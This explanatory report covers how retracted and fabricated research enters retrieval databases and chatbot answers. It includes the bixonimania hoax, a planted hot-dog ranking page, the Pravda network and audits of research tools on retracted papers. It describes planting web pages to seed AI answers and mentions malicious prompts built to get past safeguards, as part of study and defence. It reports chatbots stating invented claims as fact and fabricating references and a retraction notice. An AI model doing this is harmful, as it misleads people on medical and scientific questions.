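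Some retrieval collections go years without an update. The PubMed abstracts that Xiong and colleagues prepared for retrieval, and that Kim and colleagues reused in 2025, are on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, where MedRAG's *pubmed* page shows no change for more than two years. OpenScholar's database comes from peS2o, a collection of open-access papers that Soldaini and Lo (2023) derived from Semantic Scholar's full texts and abstracts for training language models. Semantic Scholar issues new snapshots every month, according to *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023), but the version of peS2o in OpenScholar stops at October 2024. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes another dataset that took 6.3 million papers from the same version. Corrections to Semantic Scholar's records don't reach these copies unless somebody rebuilds them.

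Different versions of one paper cause a similar problem. The authors may have posted a preprint, and their university may keep the accepted manuscript in its repository. When the journal retracts the article, the retraction notice gives the identifier of the journal's version. A builder who removes papers by identifier can therefore delete the journal article and leave the preprint, with the same false results, in the database.

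Uncorrected copies of a text can remain on the open web after the original has been corrected. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, measured this for European Union law, where the EU publishes official corrections. These errors are honest mistakes, but they spread in the same way as false papers. Gracia searched a large crawl of Italian and French web pages for 1,764 passages that the EU had corrected and found at least 124 still in their erroneous form. Of these, 113 were on pages outside the EU's own websites, where the EU could not correct them.

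### How the retraction flag gets lost

Most retracted papers are flagged somewhere. PubMed flags 88.8% of the papers in the Retraction Watch database that have a PubMed number, according to Mohasel Arjomandi. OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia looked up in October 2026. But far fewer are flagged in every index. Schneider and Salami (2023) combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science, and only 3% of the 49,924 papers were on all four. Part of the reason must be that some of the indexes do not cover some of these papers at all.

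The retraction flag is mostly lost when builders turn a record into passages. Publishers usually mark the retracted paper itself with a watermark. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* found watermarks on 101 of 108 retracted papers, notes in the text of three, and no mark on four. Readers can easily see a watermark, but software that extracts headings and paragraphs from a PDF can miss or discard it.

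The index flags retractions in a separate field, which database builders can leave out. In Soldaini and Lo's format, each document has six fields, none of which records retractions: the text, an identifier, two dates, the source collection and the version number. Anyone can look the paper up in Semantic Scholar by its identifier, but the retriever and the model do not do this automatically. The PubMed collection is similar. According to MedRAG, its entries contain identifiers, a title and an abstract.

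Separate retraction notices rarely get in either. Soldaini and Lo dropped full texts shorter than 500 words and abstracts shorter than 50, to remove badly scanned or incomplete documents. Retraction notices are often only a paragraph or two long and have no abstract, so these rules would exclude most of them.

Splitting a paper into passages separates most of its text from any remaining warning. The average full text in peS2o has about 4,400 words, and Asai and colleagues cut papers into blocks of 250 words, which makes about 18 passages. A retraction notice at the top of the paper would appear in only one of them. The title is a much better place for the warning, because OpenScholar attaches it to every block. Many publishers add "RETRACTED" to the title, but this helps only if they did so before the snapshot was taken and the index picked up the change. Tay reported that Undermind, a research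 tool, mentioned one retraction when the word was in the title it had received and missed another when it was not.

If a retracted paper isn't flagged, a model can rarely tell from the text that it was retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, without web access. Depending on the model, they wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted in 82% to 88% of cases, even though they were most likely to have read about such well-known cases in training. They raised only 28 false alarms among 34,070 sound articles, so they were close to calling everything valid. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that a system cannot give retracted evidence less weight if its status is missing from the context. In Gracia's tests on EU law,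 the larger models nearly always chose the corrected passage once it had a label.

### Counting retracted papers in peS2o

Gracia also counted the retracted papers in a large scientific corpus. He started from 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, keeping only those with a unique title of at least 30 characters. He then searched version 2 of peS2o, which holds 39 million documents, for the same titles and years, and found 12,651 matches.

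His first check of the matching failed, because only 25 of 30 cases were right. He left the rule as it was and checked 150 new cases, of which 145 were right. Scaling the matches by that precision gives

12,651 × 145/150 ≈ 12,229

retracted papers, with a 95% interval of 11,694 to 12,470. Pooling the failed check with the second one would lower the estimate only to about 11,950, so the result does not depend much on which check one trusts.

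About one in three of the retracted papers he searched for was therefore in the corpus. The share was 48% in health and biology (about 8,831 of 18,553) and about 17% in all other fields together. For 115 of the 145 correct matches (79%), nothing in peS2o mentioned the retraction. If the same rate holds for the whole count, peS2o contains roughly 9,700 retracted papers with no mention of their retraction.

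Journals had already retracted all of these papers by the time the corpus closed in January 2023, so slow retraction cannot explain these cases. The corpus builders did not carry over the retraction information. The count is also too low for anyone using the same files today, because its December 2022 cut-off excludes the record number of retractions in 2023 and all later ones.

Not all of the 12,229 papers are fraudulent. The retraction notices give errors or unreliable results as a reason for 27% of the matches, and paper mills or rigged peer review for 22%. Problems with images, such as reuse or manipulation, come up in 17% of cases, plagiarism in 11% and publishing the same work twice in 10%. Only 7% of the notices mention falsified or invented data. One notice can give several reasons.

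Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, did all the readings behind these figures, including the check of the 150 matches. A law student reviewed some of Gracia's legal examples, but no person reviewed the retraction cases. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool. He has published the readings so that others can check them. The 79% would be worth checking because it rests on only 145 papers.

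Soldaini and Lo made peS2o for training, but Asai and colleagues used version 2 as the retrieval database when they evaluated OpenScholar. Their system was therefore searching a collection that contained about 12,000 retracted papers. They used the later version for the public system, and nobody appears to have counted the retracted papers in that version.

Nobody appears to have published a direct count of retracted papers in a collection built specifically for retrieval. The closest is a count for Wikipedia, which many RAG systems search. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) reports 833 retracted papers cited on 900 pages, although editors had corrected some of the citations. The PubMed collection of Xiong and colleagues has 23.9 million abstracts. If 0.09% of them come from retracted papers, the rate Mohasel Arjomandi found for biomedicine as a whole, the collection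 contains roughly 21,000 such abstracts.

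## Can an invented disease reach chatbot answers?

An invented disease can reach chatbot answers quickly. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania and published material about it online. Within a month Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing it as real. Two blog posts were probably enough to cause this. News reports usually blame two joke-filled scientific papers, but neither was online when the chatbots first gave these answers.

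A false claim repeated by a chatbot could ordinarily have come from thousands of pages, but an invented word makes the source easier to trace. The word bixonimania was not in use before March 2024, so a chatbot that could describe the condition correctly must have got the description from the team's material or from the person asking.

### The posts, the papers and the answers

Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how text gets from the web into a language model. She was thinking of Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that developers use for training. She was therefore planning to test what models learn in training, although the results turned out to be more informative about retrieval. She made up a university and a researcher to give the disease some authority,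 and she says she put little effort into publicizing it.

The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium on 15 March 2024. On 26 April a paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on Preprints.org, a preprint server supported by the publisher MDPI. It described software that recognised the disease from pink eyelids with 92% accuracy. A second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and reported a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light raised pigmentation around the eyes by 15%, compared with less than 2% in the control group.

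Anyone who read either paper through would have noticed something wrong. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The first paper states that "this entire paper is made up" and thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second reports recruiting "fifty made-up individuals" with money from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. Other signs take a little knowledge to spot. The disease's name ends in "-mania", a suffix that belongs to psychiatry. The Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin by its reaction to sunlight, runs from type I to type VI, but the trial reports on types Q and Z. The "blue" light in both papers has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red.

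The server let both papers through anyway, the second within two days of submission.

The location of these signs matters for a RAG system because some databases, like the PubMed collection, store only abstracts. Neither abstract says that the work is invented, so a model using such a database would have received a rare disorder, an accuracy figure and a prevalence of 1 in 90,000, all in ordinary medical prose, a format that models are more likely to accept claims in. The second abstract does mention skin types Q and Z, which a model might recognize as fake. The second paper also supplies its own supporting literature, since three of its nine references have bixonimania in their titles.

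The first reported answers date from 13 April 2024, when Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Heilig notes in *BIXONIMANIA & CO* that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, outlined the disease's prevalence on 27 April. ChatGPT also told users that month whether their symptoms might mean they had it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

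Almost two years later the answers were still mixed. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 ChatGPT told the journal Nature that bixonimania was probably "a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then called it real a few days later. OpenAI said that the models behind ChatGPT had become much better at giving safe, accurate medical information. According to Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease*, Google said that it was open about the limits of generative AI and that Gemini advises people to consult professionals. Neither company explained where the answers came from, and OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with two opposite answers in one week.

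Nature published its report on 7 April 2026. Three days later, the server withdrew the second paper, which had been online for 704 days. The reason listed on the paper's page is "fabricated and non-authentic content". The first paper is also gone from the server, though a web archive still has a copy.

### What the dates rule out

The table sets each reported answer against the material that was online at the time.

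| Answer | Blog posts | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot and Gemini, 13 April 2024 | Online for 29 days | Not yet submitted | Not yet submitted |
| Perplexity, 27 April 2024 | Online for 43 days | Online for 1 day | Not yet submitted |
| ChatGPT, April 2024 (day not given) | Online for 17 to 46 days | Online for 4 days at most | Not yet submitted |
| ChatGPT, March 2026 | Two years old | Online for 23 months | Online for 22 months |

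The Copilot and Gemini answers came before *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* was online. According to the server's record, the paper was received on 15 April, two days after the answers, approved on 25 April and put online the next morning. The paper's reference list cites a Medium page as accessed on 30 March, so the blog material was online before the answers.

The paper full of Star Trek jokes was not yet available for chatbots to read on 13 April, but some retellings wrongly put the paper before the chatbots' answers. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) gives 15 March as the paper's publication date, and Tangermann says the chatbots were discussing the disease within weeks of the papers' upload. Both accounts imply that the chatbots read the paper and believed it.

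The first answers are also unlikely to have come from training. Developers normally stop collecting training text months before a model's release, so a blog post from mid-March had little chance of shaping a chatbot in public use by mid-April. Live search is a more likely source, though not a certain one, because chatbots that can search the web don't do so for every question. Companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web. So why don't they*.

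Perplexity's answer doesn't show which page it had retrieved. Nature reported that Perplexity gave a figure of one in 90,000, which matches the abstract of the first paper, online since a day earlier. But one of the Medium posts, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", may well have given the same number, and that post is no longer online.

By 2026, dates can no longer establish whether a chatbot learned the disease's name in training or found it in a search. Models trained since 2024 could have learned it from the posts or the papers, and a search could still find both papers. The change in ChatGPT's answer in March may mean that it searched the web on one occasion and relied on its parameters on the other, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

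### What nobody measured

The experiment had no control condition. A chatbot may accept any plausible medical name that a user mentions, even if no page about it exists. Asking about a second invented disease that nobody has written about would test this. The parts of Copilot's reply quoted in news reports contain nothing specific and would fit almost any unfamiliar name. Gemini's reply is better evidence because it mentions blue light, which nobody could guess from the word bixonimania. However, according to Smithsonian magazine, some of the team's questions named the disease and others asked about eyelid colour caused by blue light. If the question to Gemini mentioned blue light, Gemini could have repeated it from there.

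The team also entered its questions by hand. The published accounts include examples of the chatbots' answers but not how often the chatbots accepted the disease as real.

Osmanovic Thunström's description of a typical conversation suggests that the chatbot did not readily mention bixonimania. When she gave only her symptoms, it suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out, said she spent a lot of time in front of a screen and mentioned blue-light glasses. The chatbot then suggested other conditions, such as hyperpigmentation, and finally bixonimania. Somebody with sore eyes who asked a single question would probably have heard about conjunctivitis. The risk is greater for someone who has already seen the word and asks what it means.

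Researchers could run a firmer test by inventing a list of disease names and publishing pages about a randomly chosen half of them. They would then ask the same questions about every name many times, with web search on and off. The difference in answers between the two halves with search on would measure the effect of the pages. Any difference with search off would have to come from training. The drawback is that such a test would put more false medical text on the web. Osmanovic Thunström consulted physicians and patients to minimize the harm from even this one mild condition.

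### From a fake preprint to a peer-reviewed journal

The disease also fooled people. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. Patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, and those with mild darkening averaged 3.1. In discussing this result, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and cite the fake trial. The journal Cureus published the paper in November 2024 after peer review.

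This sentence is more dangerous to a RAG system than the preprint it cites. It contains no jokes, and it comes from a peer-reviewed article about real patients, whose full text is in PubMed Central. A system that excluded preprints would have kept out both fake papers but still admitted this article's mention of the disease. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat bixonimania as real. This is plausible, but she does not report comparing answers from before and after the citation.

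Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication and only after Nature had asked about it. *Retraction* (2026) mentions three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and says that the editors had lost confidence in the work's accuracy and provenance. The authors disagreed with the decision. The paper contains one plainly false statement, but the notice does not say that the authors invented their patients or measurements, so the rest may be sound.

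The notice never uses the word bixonimania. A keyword search for the disease would therefore match the paper and miss its retraction.

### Data voids

Two blog posts could have this much influence because they had no competition. No dermatologist had written that bixonimania does not exist, since nobody had any reason to. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft introduced the term "data void" in 2018 for search queries about which little or no reliable information exists. Whoever publishes first on the topic of such a query supplies most of the results.

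The scoring formulas add to the effect. In a common version of BM25, the word-matching method, each word in the question has the weight

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of passages in the database and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose that two passages in a collection of 23.9 million, the size of the PubMed collection, contain "bixonimania", and that 20,000 contain "eyelid". The weights are then 16.1 and 7.1. A passage that matches the invented word gets more than twice as much credit for it as for "eyelid", and only two passages can get that credit at all. Commercial search engines also consider things like a site's reputation, but reputation can't favour a reliable page about bixonimania if there isn't one.

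If a disease supposedly affects 1 person in 90,000 but no textbook or clinical guideline mentions it, that absence is evidence that the disease isn't real. A model could use this evidence, but a standard RAG system doesn't provide it. The model receives only the retrieved passages, with no count of the sources that don't mention the disease.

News outlets covered the bixonimania hoax in April 2026, and a search for the word now finds their articles. A chatbot that answers correctly today may do so only because it can retrieve better sources. For the same reason, nobody can repeat the original test with the same word.

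Little has been published on many real medical topics, such as newly described syndromes, recently approved drugs and the role of one gene in one rare tumour. Paper mills do much of their business in topics of the last kind. If they work from templates, as Scancar and colleagues hypothesised, a fabricated paper may be the only study of its exact combination of gene and tumour. A chatbot asked about that combination would retrieve the fabricated paper, and nothing else in the database would contradict it.

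### A planted page about hot dogs

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, ran a quicker test by publishing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that did not exist. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as fact.

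This demonstrates retrieval more clearly than bixonimania does, because the page was less than a day old and no developer trains and releases a model that quickly. The topic was also close to a pure data void, since nobody else had ranked journalists on it, and believing the claim would not harm a reader. The result is therefore little evidence about questions on which good sources exist, and a test of one page on one topic cannot show how often this happens.

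### The Pravda network

Researchers can also test chatbots on claims that other people do write about, such as those spread by the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Two research teams that did this got very different numbers.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to them in three ways, and about 33% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim. Later that year, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, reported that only 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation.

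Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that NewsGuard uses neutral prompts, leading prompts that assume the false claim is true, and malicious prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Two of the three kinds are meant to make the chatbot fail. This is a fair way to test what a hostile user could extract, but the average does not describe what an ordinary user would see. The two studies also covered different chatbots and claims.

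The two studies agree more closely on how often the chatbots linked to the network's sites. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of the 450 answers (12%) did, and in the academic study 8% did. Chatbots therefore do seem to retrieve these sites, but not often, and the studies disagree more about what the chatbots did with them. Alyukov and colleagues found that the chatbots mostly described such sources as unverified or disputed. Euronews (2025) reports a worse case from a later NewsGuard audit, in which six chatbots stated a false claim as fact and several of them linked to Pravda sites.

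That later audit covered false news claims in general, and the share of answers containing them had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. The share may have risen partly because chatbots had become more willing to answer. According to Axios, most of them declined many questions about news and politics in 2024, which kept them from repeating false claims in response to those questions. The share also varied widely by product, from 57% for Inflection's chatbot to 17% for Gemini, with Claude also among the lowest.

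Neither Pravda study can show that the network caused the false answers. The same claims circulate on social media and other sites, and they contain no unique word, like "bixonimania", that would identify their source. Alyukov and colleagues think that data voids explain their results better than deliberate manipulation of the models, because the chatbots tended to cite the network when reliable coverage was scarce. If they are right, publishing accurate pages on neglected questions would protect chatbots' answers by filling those voids. Blocking known bad sites would leave the voids open to new ones.

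## Do AI research tools warn about retracted papers?

Most AI research tools did not reliably warn about retracted papers in the audits published up to October 2026. Research tools and chatbots that could search often cited retracted papers without a warning. Models that could not search rarely recognised a retraction, even a famous one. The systematic audits all used models released in 2025 or earlier.

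It is easier to test a tool with retracted papers than with an invented disease. The journal has published a notice, so an auditor knows in advance what the tool should report and can ask about dozens of papers in the same way. The test shows whether the tool warns the user, but not whether its answer is false, and it doesn't cover fraudulent papers that no journal has retracted.

### Nine free tools and fifteen retracted papers

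The audit with the widest range of tools ran from June to September 2025. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of six general chatbots and three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which find scholarly papers and summarise them. They chose the ten most-cited retracted papers on Retraction Watch's list and the five that journals had retracted closest to 23 May 2025. Thirteen of the 15 were medical. For each paper they gave the tool five requests:

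1. an overview of publications on the paper's keywords
2. relevant articles on the same keywords
3. a summary of the paper, identified by title and authors
4. whether the paper is retracted
5. why it is retracted

Two researchers marked every answer right or wrong. The first two requests each asked for a topic overview, which was marked wrong if it included the retracted paper without a warning. A tool counted as handling a paper correctly only if it got all five answers right. The researchers made each request twice to see whether the mark changed.

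| Tool | Papers with all five answers right | Papers in topic overviews without a warning | Marks that changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 75 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 75 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 75 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 12 of 75 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 17 of 75 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 8 of 75 |
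| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 75 |
| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 8 of 75 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 19 of 75 |

Labenbacher and colleagues analysed a tenth tool, OpenEvidence, separately because it is only for health professionals and covers only medical literature. They reported in the study's preprint that it did well on the topic overviews but got all five answers right for only 2 of 13 papers.

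A test of 15 papers is too small to rank the general chatbots reliably. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT 5's score runs from about 30% to 75%. The three scores of zero are harder to explain by chance. If ChatGPT 5 and a research tool were equally good, a gap as wide as 8 to 0 would occur in only about two of every thousand such tests.

The headline scores also look worse than a count of single answers would, because a tool had to answer all five requests about a paper correctly. A tool that answered each request correctly 88% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five right for 0.88^5, or 53%, of the papers, which is ChatGPT 5's score. Under the strict marking, an answer that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without stating that it was retracted counted as wrong. This is defensible, because a reader can't infer a retraction from those words, but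 it treats a partial warning the same as no warning.

The marking was lenient towards tools that simply failed to find the retracted paper, because they passed the first two requests. Copilot's good result on overviews could therefore reflect caution or a weak search. To check this, Labenbacher and colleagues later gave the tools keywords from articles that were not retracted, and the tools found the right article in up to 90% of cases. But 90% was the best result, and the companies had updated the tools by then. The control shows that such a search can work, but not that Copilot's search worked in the summer of 2025.

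ChatGPT 4 also wrote the keywords for papers that had none, which may have helped it slightly. The keywords the other chatbots chose overlapped with ChatGPT 4's by 68% to 74%.

A tool that misses a retraction does not always give a wrong answer. One of the ten most-cited papers is a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal retracted it in 2018 over faults in the randomisation and at the same time republished the trial with a corrected analysis, which reached a similar conclusion. Citing the original without a warning would therefore do little to mislead readers about the diet.

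### Questions built from retracted findings

A question can also lead a chatbot to a retracted paper by describing the paper's finding. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that ...?" and put them to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3. The right answer to such a question is to name the paper and mention that it was retracted.

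ChatGPT based 74 of its 93 answers on a retracted paper and mentioned the retraction in 47 of them (46 in the paper's results table). Grok based 69 answers on one and mentioned the retraction in 32. About 27 of ChatGPT's answers and 37 of Grok's would therefore have given users no warning. Chauhan writes, in a summary of the study, that the three chatbots used 84 of the 93 papers. This makes sense only as the number that at least one of them used, since ChatGPT and Grok had 59 in common and 74 + 69 − 59 = 84.

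DeepSeek invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. It used only one retracted paper, so it would have ranked first in an audit that counted only the use of retracted papers. Yao and colleagues also asked about 20 papers that were not retracted, from the same journals and years as 20 of the retracted ones. DeepSeek identified none of them and invented references for all 20, while Grok gave the correct title for 16. None of the three chatbots described any of these papers as retracted.

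The methods section does not record whether web search was on. ChatGPT was probably searching, since it gave links in half of its answers about the 20 sound papers. DeepSeek invented titles, so it seems to have been running without search. Part of the difference between the chatbots may therefore come from their settings.

Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee who worked on that study, had earlier tested ChatGPT with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues say the ChatGPT test found unacknowledged retracted work in more than 70% of prompts, which is inconsistent with MIT Technology Review's count.

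In June 2025 MIT Technology Review used the same 21 retracted papers to test four tools advertised for research. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5. None of the tools mentioned a retraction. The tools did worse than ChatGPT partly because they were better at finding the papers.

### What the vendors changed

Christian Salem, co-founder of Consensus, told MIT Technology Review that until recently the company "didn't have great retraction data" in its search engine. He said it had since begun to combine data from publishers, aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When MIT Technology Review repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the 21 papers, down from 18.

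That comparison is useful because it used the same papers and tool both times. Some of the fall from 18 to 5 could be noise, since Consensus had the highest share of changed marks in Labenbacher and colleagues' test, but the fall is too large for noise alone. Better data in the search engine probably explains most of it. Labenbacher and colleagues tested the July version of Consensus, so its poor result may have come from before the new data had taken full effect.

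Elicit said it removed papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted and was still adding other sources, but it missed five of the 21 papers. OpenAlex now flags nearly all older retractions, so Elicit may have missed these five because OpenAlex's records were less complete in mid-2025 or because its copy of those records was out of date.

Ai2, the research institute that makes ScholarQA, said its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity replied that it did not claim to be 100% accurate, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on Gu's results. These replies date from September 2025 or earlier, and the companies may have changed their tools again since.

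Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, cautioned that its database of retractions is not comprehensive. People have to enter the records by hand for them to be accurate, and he said a complete database would take more resources than anyone has. A tool that checks every paper against the database will therefore still miss some retracted papers.

### Famous and obscure retractions

The librarian Aaron Tay compared how academic tools treat a famous retraction and an obscure one. The famous paper was a 2020 study in *Nature Communications* about mentorship and the later success of junior scientists. It drew wide criticism before the journal retracted it. The obscure paper also appeared in 2020, and its journal retracted it with little publicity in June 2021 after a reader noticed errors in the analysis. Tay turned each title into a question and put it to each tool.

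Elicit, Ai2 ScholarQA and the "deep research" modes of general chatbots, which run many web searches before writing a report, all mentioned the famous paper's retraction. Scopus AI left the paper out. Scite's assistant, SciSpace, Undermind and the library tool Primo summarised it without a warning.

ScholarQA gave no warning about the obscure paper. According to Tay, this is because the tool had picked up the first retraction from articles that discussed it, and no article discussed the second. This fits Ai2's statement that ScholarQA does not look up retractions. The deep research modes of OpenAI and Gemini succeeded again because they found a Retraction Watch post about the case. Undermind succeeded this time because the title in its index included the word "RETRACTED".

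Three tools were hard to score because Tay could barely get them to find the obscure paper. SciSpace returned it only after he filtered by year and journal. The scite assistant used it only after he built a custom collection containing it, and Elicit never found it. He suspects that some tools rank flagged papers much lower, and that the famous paper still appeared because its many citations offset the penalty. If he is right, these tools are best at keeping rarely cited retracted papers out of their results. But the evidence is only one paper of each kind, and Elicit may not have indexed the obscure one.

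MSK Library, at a New York cancer centre, describes a similar test in *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*. It searched for a single study, on tamoxifen and breast cancer that had spread to the brain. The journal retracted the study on 12 May 2025, and PubMed and the publisher both clearly labelled it as retracted.

SciSpace, Consensus and Elicit all found the retracted paper, but none of them put a warning in the search result or summary. SciSpace offered what looked like the original PDF, without a retraction stamp. When asked whether the paper was retracted, its chat function replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." Consensus linked to the publisher's page, where a reader would see a red banner. Elicit showed a newer copy with "RETRACTED" across every page.

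The SciSpace reply suggests why the tool scored zero in the Graz audit. A tool that answers only from a copy of a paper not marked as retracted cannot report the retraction, so it will always fail the fourth request.

Elicit, SciSpace and the scite assistant also gave no warning when Tay uploaded retracted PDFs, whether or not the files were stamped as retracted. NotebookLM and the two chatbots had given no warning either.

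### Asking a chatbot to check a reference list

An author might paste a list of references into a chatbot and ask which ones are retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots this way. Of the 132 papers on their list, 50 were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who tops Retraction Watch's leaderboard for retractions. Another 50 were Boldt papers that had not been retracted, and the remaining 32 were by other people named J. Boldt.

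On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly listed almost 18% of Boldt's other papers as retracted, and about 4.5% of papers by other authors with his surname. The difference suggests that the author's reputation partly influenced the chatbots' answers. These errors harm Boldt's honest co-authors and scientists who share his surname.

Such error rates would make the method useless on an ordinary list. Among 100,000 biomedical references, about 100 would be retracted if the list matched the literature as a whole. A chatbot that caught half of those and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the rest would find 50 retracted papers but also flag about 4,500 that had not been retracted, or 90 for each correct catch. The false-alarm rate may be much lower for authors with less notorious names, but it would have to fall to about 0.05% for half of the flagged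 papers to be retracted.

Three months later, the researchers retested seven of the chatbots with the original prompt and a shorter one. Many answers were now hedged, describing a paper as "worth double-checking" or as likely to be one of the retracted ones. Metze called this useless in practice, since the author still has to look up each paper. A hedged answer is arguably better than a confident accusation, but a lookup in the Retraction Watch database would show directly whether the paper had been retracted.

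### Models that cannot search

Without search, a model can warn that a paper was retracted only if it learned this in training. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in September 2024. They used Retraction Watch and the citation index Scopus to pick 217 papers that had drawn a great deal of attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Most were retracted. The rest included papers with corrections or expressions of concern, and 11 with only unofficial criticism, for instance on PubPeer.

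The researchers gave the model each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to grade the research on the scale British universities use, from one star to four ("world leading"). None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers averaged between three and four stars. Training dates explain little of this, because only eight of the papers first drew serious concerns after the model's training data ended.

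The prompt did not ask about retraction, so the model could in principle have had the information and left it out. It was also grading the abstract it was given, and a fabricated study can have an excellent abstract. Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted* reports that the computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff was not convinced by the method. She blamed journals and universities for marking retractions so poorly that people also struggle to spot them.

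In a second test, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the 610 answers were positive to some degree, and the model called a claim false only seven times. For 12 claims, it answered "true" all ten times. Its answers were more cautious on some health topics, and all ten expressed doubt for each of five claims, three of them about COVID-19.

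A retracted claim may still be correct, so two-thirds is not an error rate. One of the 61 claims was that lawns left unmown in May attract more kinds of pollinator, which is plausible whatever was wrong with the study. The test also didn't compare the retracted claims with claims from sound papers, so it can't show whether the model was more sceptical of the retracted ones. Thelwall and colleagues found one claim that was plainly false, about the earliest known species of cheetah, whose only fossil was a forgery. The journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

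Thelwall's 2026 study removed the first ambiguity by asking three open models directly whether each of 161 of these papers had been retracted. All the retractions came at least nine months before the models' training data ended, yet OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised only 29 of them, Google's Gemma 3 only 25 and DeepSeek R1 only 19. The models therefore seldom identified a retraction even when asked.

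All three models, however, recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have overlapped on about half a paper on average, so their training data had evidently included information about some retractions. But Thelwall found that the detailed reasons the models gave were usually wrong. For example, Gemma correctly reported that a paper on near-ambient superconductivity was retracted and mentioned data fabrication, but the journal's notice cited the origin of the materials, the measurements and how the authors had processed their data.

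The same models wrongly labelled sound papers as retracted only 28 times, an error rate below 0.1%. Metze's chatbots did far worse, probably because their prompt included a notorious name and implied that some of the listed papers were retracted. In one case, one of Thelwall's models wrote a whole retraction notice for a mathematical paper, with an invented journal reference and a list of works the authors had supposedly copied.

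Missing retraction notices in the training data may largely explain why models fail to recognize retracted papers. A corpus like peS2o lacks the notices for most of the retracted papers it contains. This cannot fully explain the failures on the widely discussed papers that Thelwall studied, since many news sites reported those retractions. He suggests that a model may not retain such reports, or may store them in a way that a prompt with the paper's title and abstract does not retrieve.

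### Is the database or the model at fault?

The audits differ in how far they can locate a failure.

| Test | System | Papers | Result | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labenbacher and colleagues | Nine free tools | 15 retracted | All five answers right for 0 to 8 papers | The design cannot tell |
| Yao and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3, Grok 3 (search settings not recorded) | 93 retracted, 20 sound | Retraction mentioned in 47, 0 and 32 answers | Unclear |
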